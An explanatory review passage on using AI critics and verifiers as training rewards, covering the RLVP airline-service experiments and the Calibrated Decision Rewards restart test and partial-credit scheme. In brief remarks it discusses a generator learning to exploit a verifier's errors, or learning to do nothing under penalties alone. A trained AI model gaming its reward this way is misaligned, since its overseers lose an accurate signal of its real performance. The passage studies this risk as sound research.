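A critic that helps diagnose failures can still fail as a reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) used an agent's own model as the critic, so it was not a trained verifier of either kind. In simulated airline customer service conversations, the agent sometimes broke no procedural rule but did the wrong thing for the customer. The critic predicted these failures with an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for a set of written rules.

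When Li and Shi used the criticism as a training reward, the agent's average score fell from 0.01 to zero. With a reward for the outcome alone, it rose from 0.09 to 0.50.

A second experiment, on consumer-service tasks, compared the critic with a program that detects rule violations perfectly. The critic found every violation, and 94% of its flags were right. Agents penalised by the program averaged 0.38 violations per task and had a success rate of 0.33. Agents penalised by the critic averaged 0.94 violations per task and never succeeded. A frozen copy of the critic led to equally poor results, so Li and Shi attribute the failure to the critic's "false-positive rate" of about 6%, not to changes in the critic during training.

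That 6% is the share of the critic's flags that were wrong, not the share of sound actions that it flagged. If the critic correctly flags 94 violations and wrongly flags 6 sound actions, its false alarm rate is 6% when there are 100 sound actions and 0.6% when there are 1,000. So the 6% can't be compared directly with the 3% per step in the earlier example.

The evidence that such a small error rate caused the failure is also thin. Li and Shi ran each version three times, and a success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 matches one successful run and two failures. The agents in this experiment also received only penalties. Li and Shi show elsewhere in the paper that penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing, so the critic's false flags may have been only part of the problem.

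False flags are still a concern because their share grows as a generator improves. If training removed nine tenths of the 94 real violations while the critic kept raising 6 false flags, about 39% of its flags would be wrong. Late in training, a generator would be learning more and more from the verifier's mistakes. *RL Tango* limited this risk by shrinking the weight of its step rewards over the run.

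### Whether success drops at the flagged step

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a verifier's error locations on a generator's own failures. Their verifier is a 26-billion-parameter model from their company, FuturixAI. It reads a solution and gives a probability for each possible position of the first error, without writing a critique. It learned to answer general multiple-choice questions and was trained with neither step labels nor verdict-only reinforcement learning. On ProcessBench it scored 77.2, compared with 72.2 in the same test for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on step labels.

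The researchers took 800 failed solutions to hard problems and had the generator, Qwen3-1.7B, finish each one again. It made four attempts from just before the flagged step and four from just after it. If the flagged step is the error, including it should make success less likely:

| Step chosen by | Success from just before the step | Success from just after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.1% | 9.7% |
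| A standard judge built on the same base model | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| The decision model | 13.3% | 6.9% |

Success roughly halved at the step the decision model flagged and didn't drop at a random one. This is good evidence that the model often flags steps that affect the outcome. It doesn't prove that those steps are wrong, because a valid step can also lower the chance of success, as the common denominator did in the sum of fractions. Without human labels for these solutions, we also can't tell how large the drop would be for a verifier that was always right.

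The researchers then gave a generator partial credit for how far a failed solution got before its first error. In a solution with n steps, the credit is half of

progress = q(none) + Σₖ q(k) × (k − 1)/n,

where q(k) is the verifier's probability that step k is the first error, and q(none) its probability that there is no error. Suppose the verifier reads Tim's five-step solution and gives step 3 a probability of 0.8, step 5 a probability of 0.1 and no error a probability of 0.1. Progress is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.50. If it swapped the probabilities for steps 3 and 5, progress would be 0.78, and the generator would earn more for the same mistake.

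Agnihotri and Kapoor trained generators on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed, and tested them on MATH-500:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Answer key | 75.3% |
| Answer key plus partial credit | 75.7% |
| Decision model only, including partial credit | 74.1% |

Partial credit added 0.4 points to the answer key, which is well within the noise for one run of each version. The decision model was less reliable on these problems. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The generator didn't learn to exploit this, since the share of wrong answers that the model judged correct stayed at 9% to 10%. But training lasted only 50 steps, and a longer run might have exposed weaknesses that this one didn't.

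In a separate run on a wider range of problems, the decision model raised accuracy to 76.8%, almost the same as the answer key's 76.9%. But the reward was the estimated probability that the final answer was correct, so the run didn't test error localisation.

The restart test needs only a generator and problems with known answers, so researchers could repeat it throughout a training run. Running it on the generator's latest failures would check whether a verifier trained only on final correctness still flags steps that matter.
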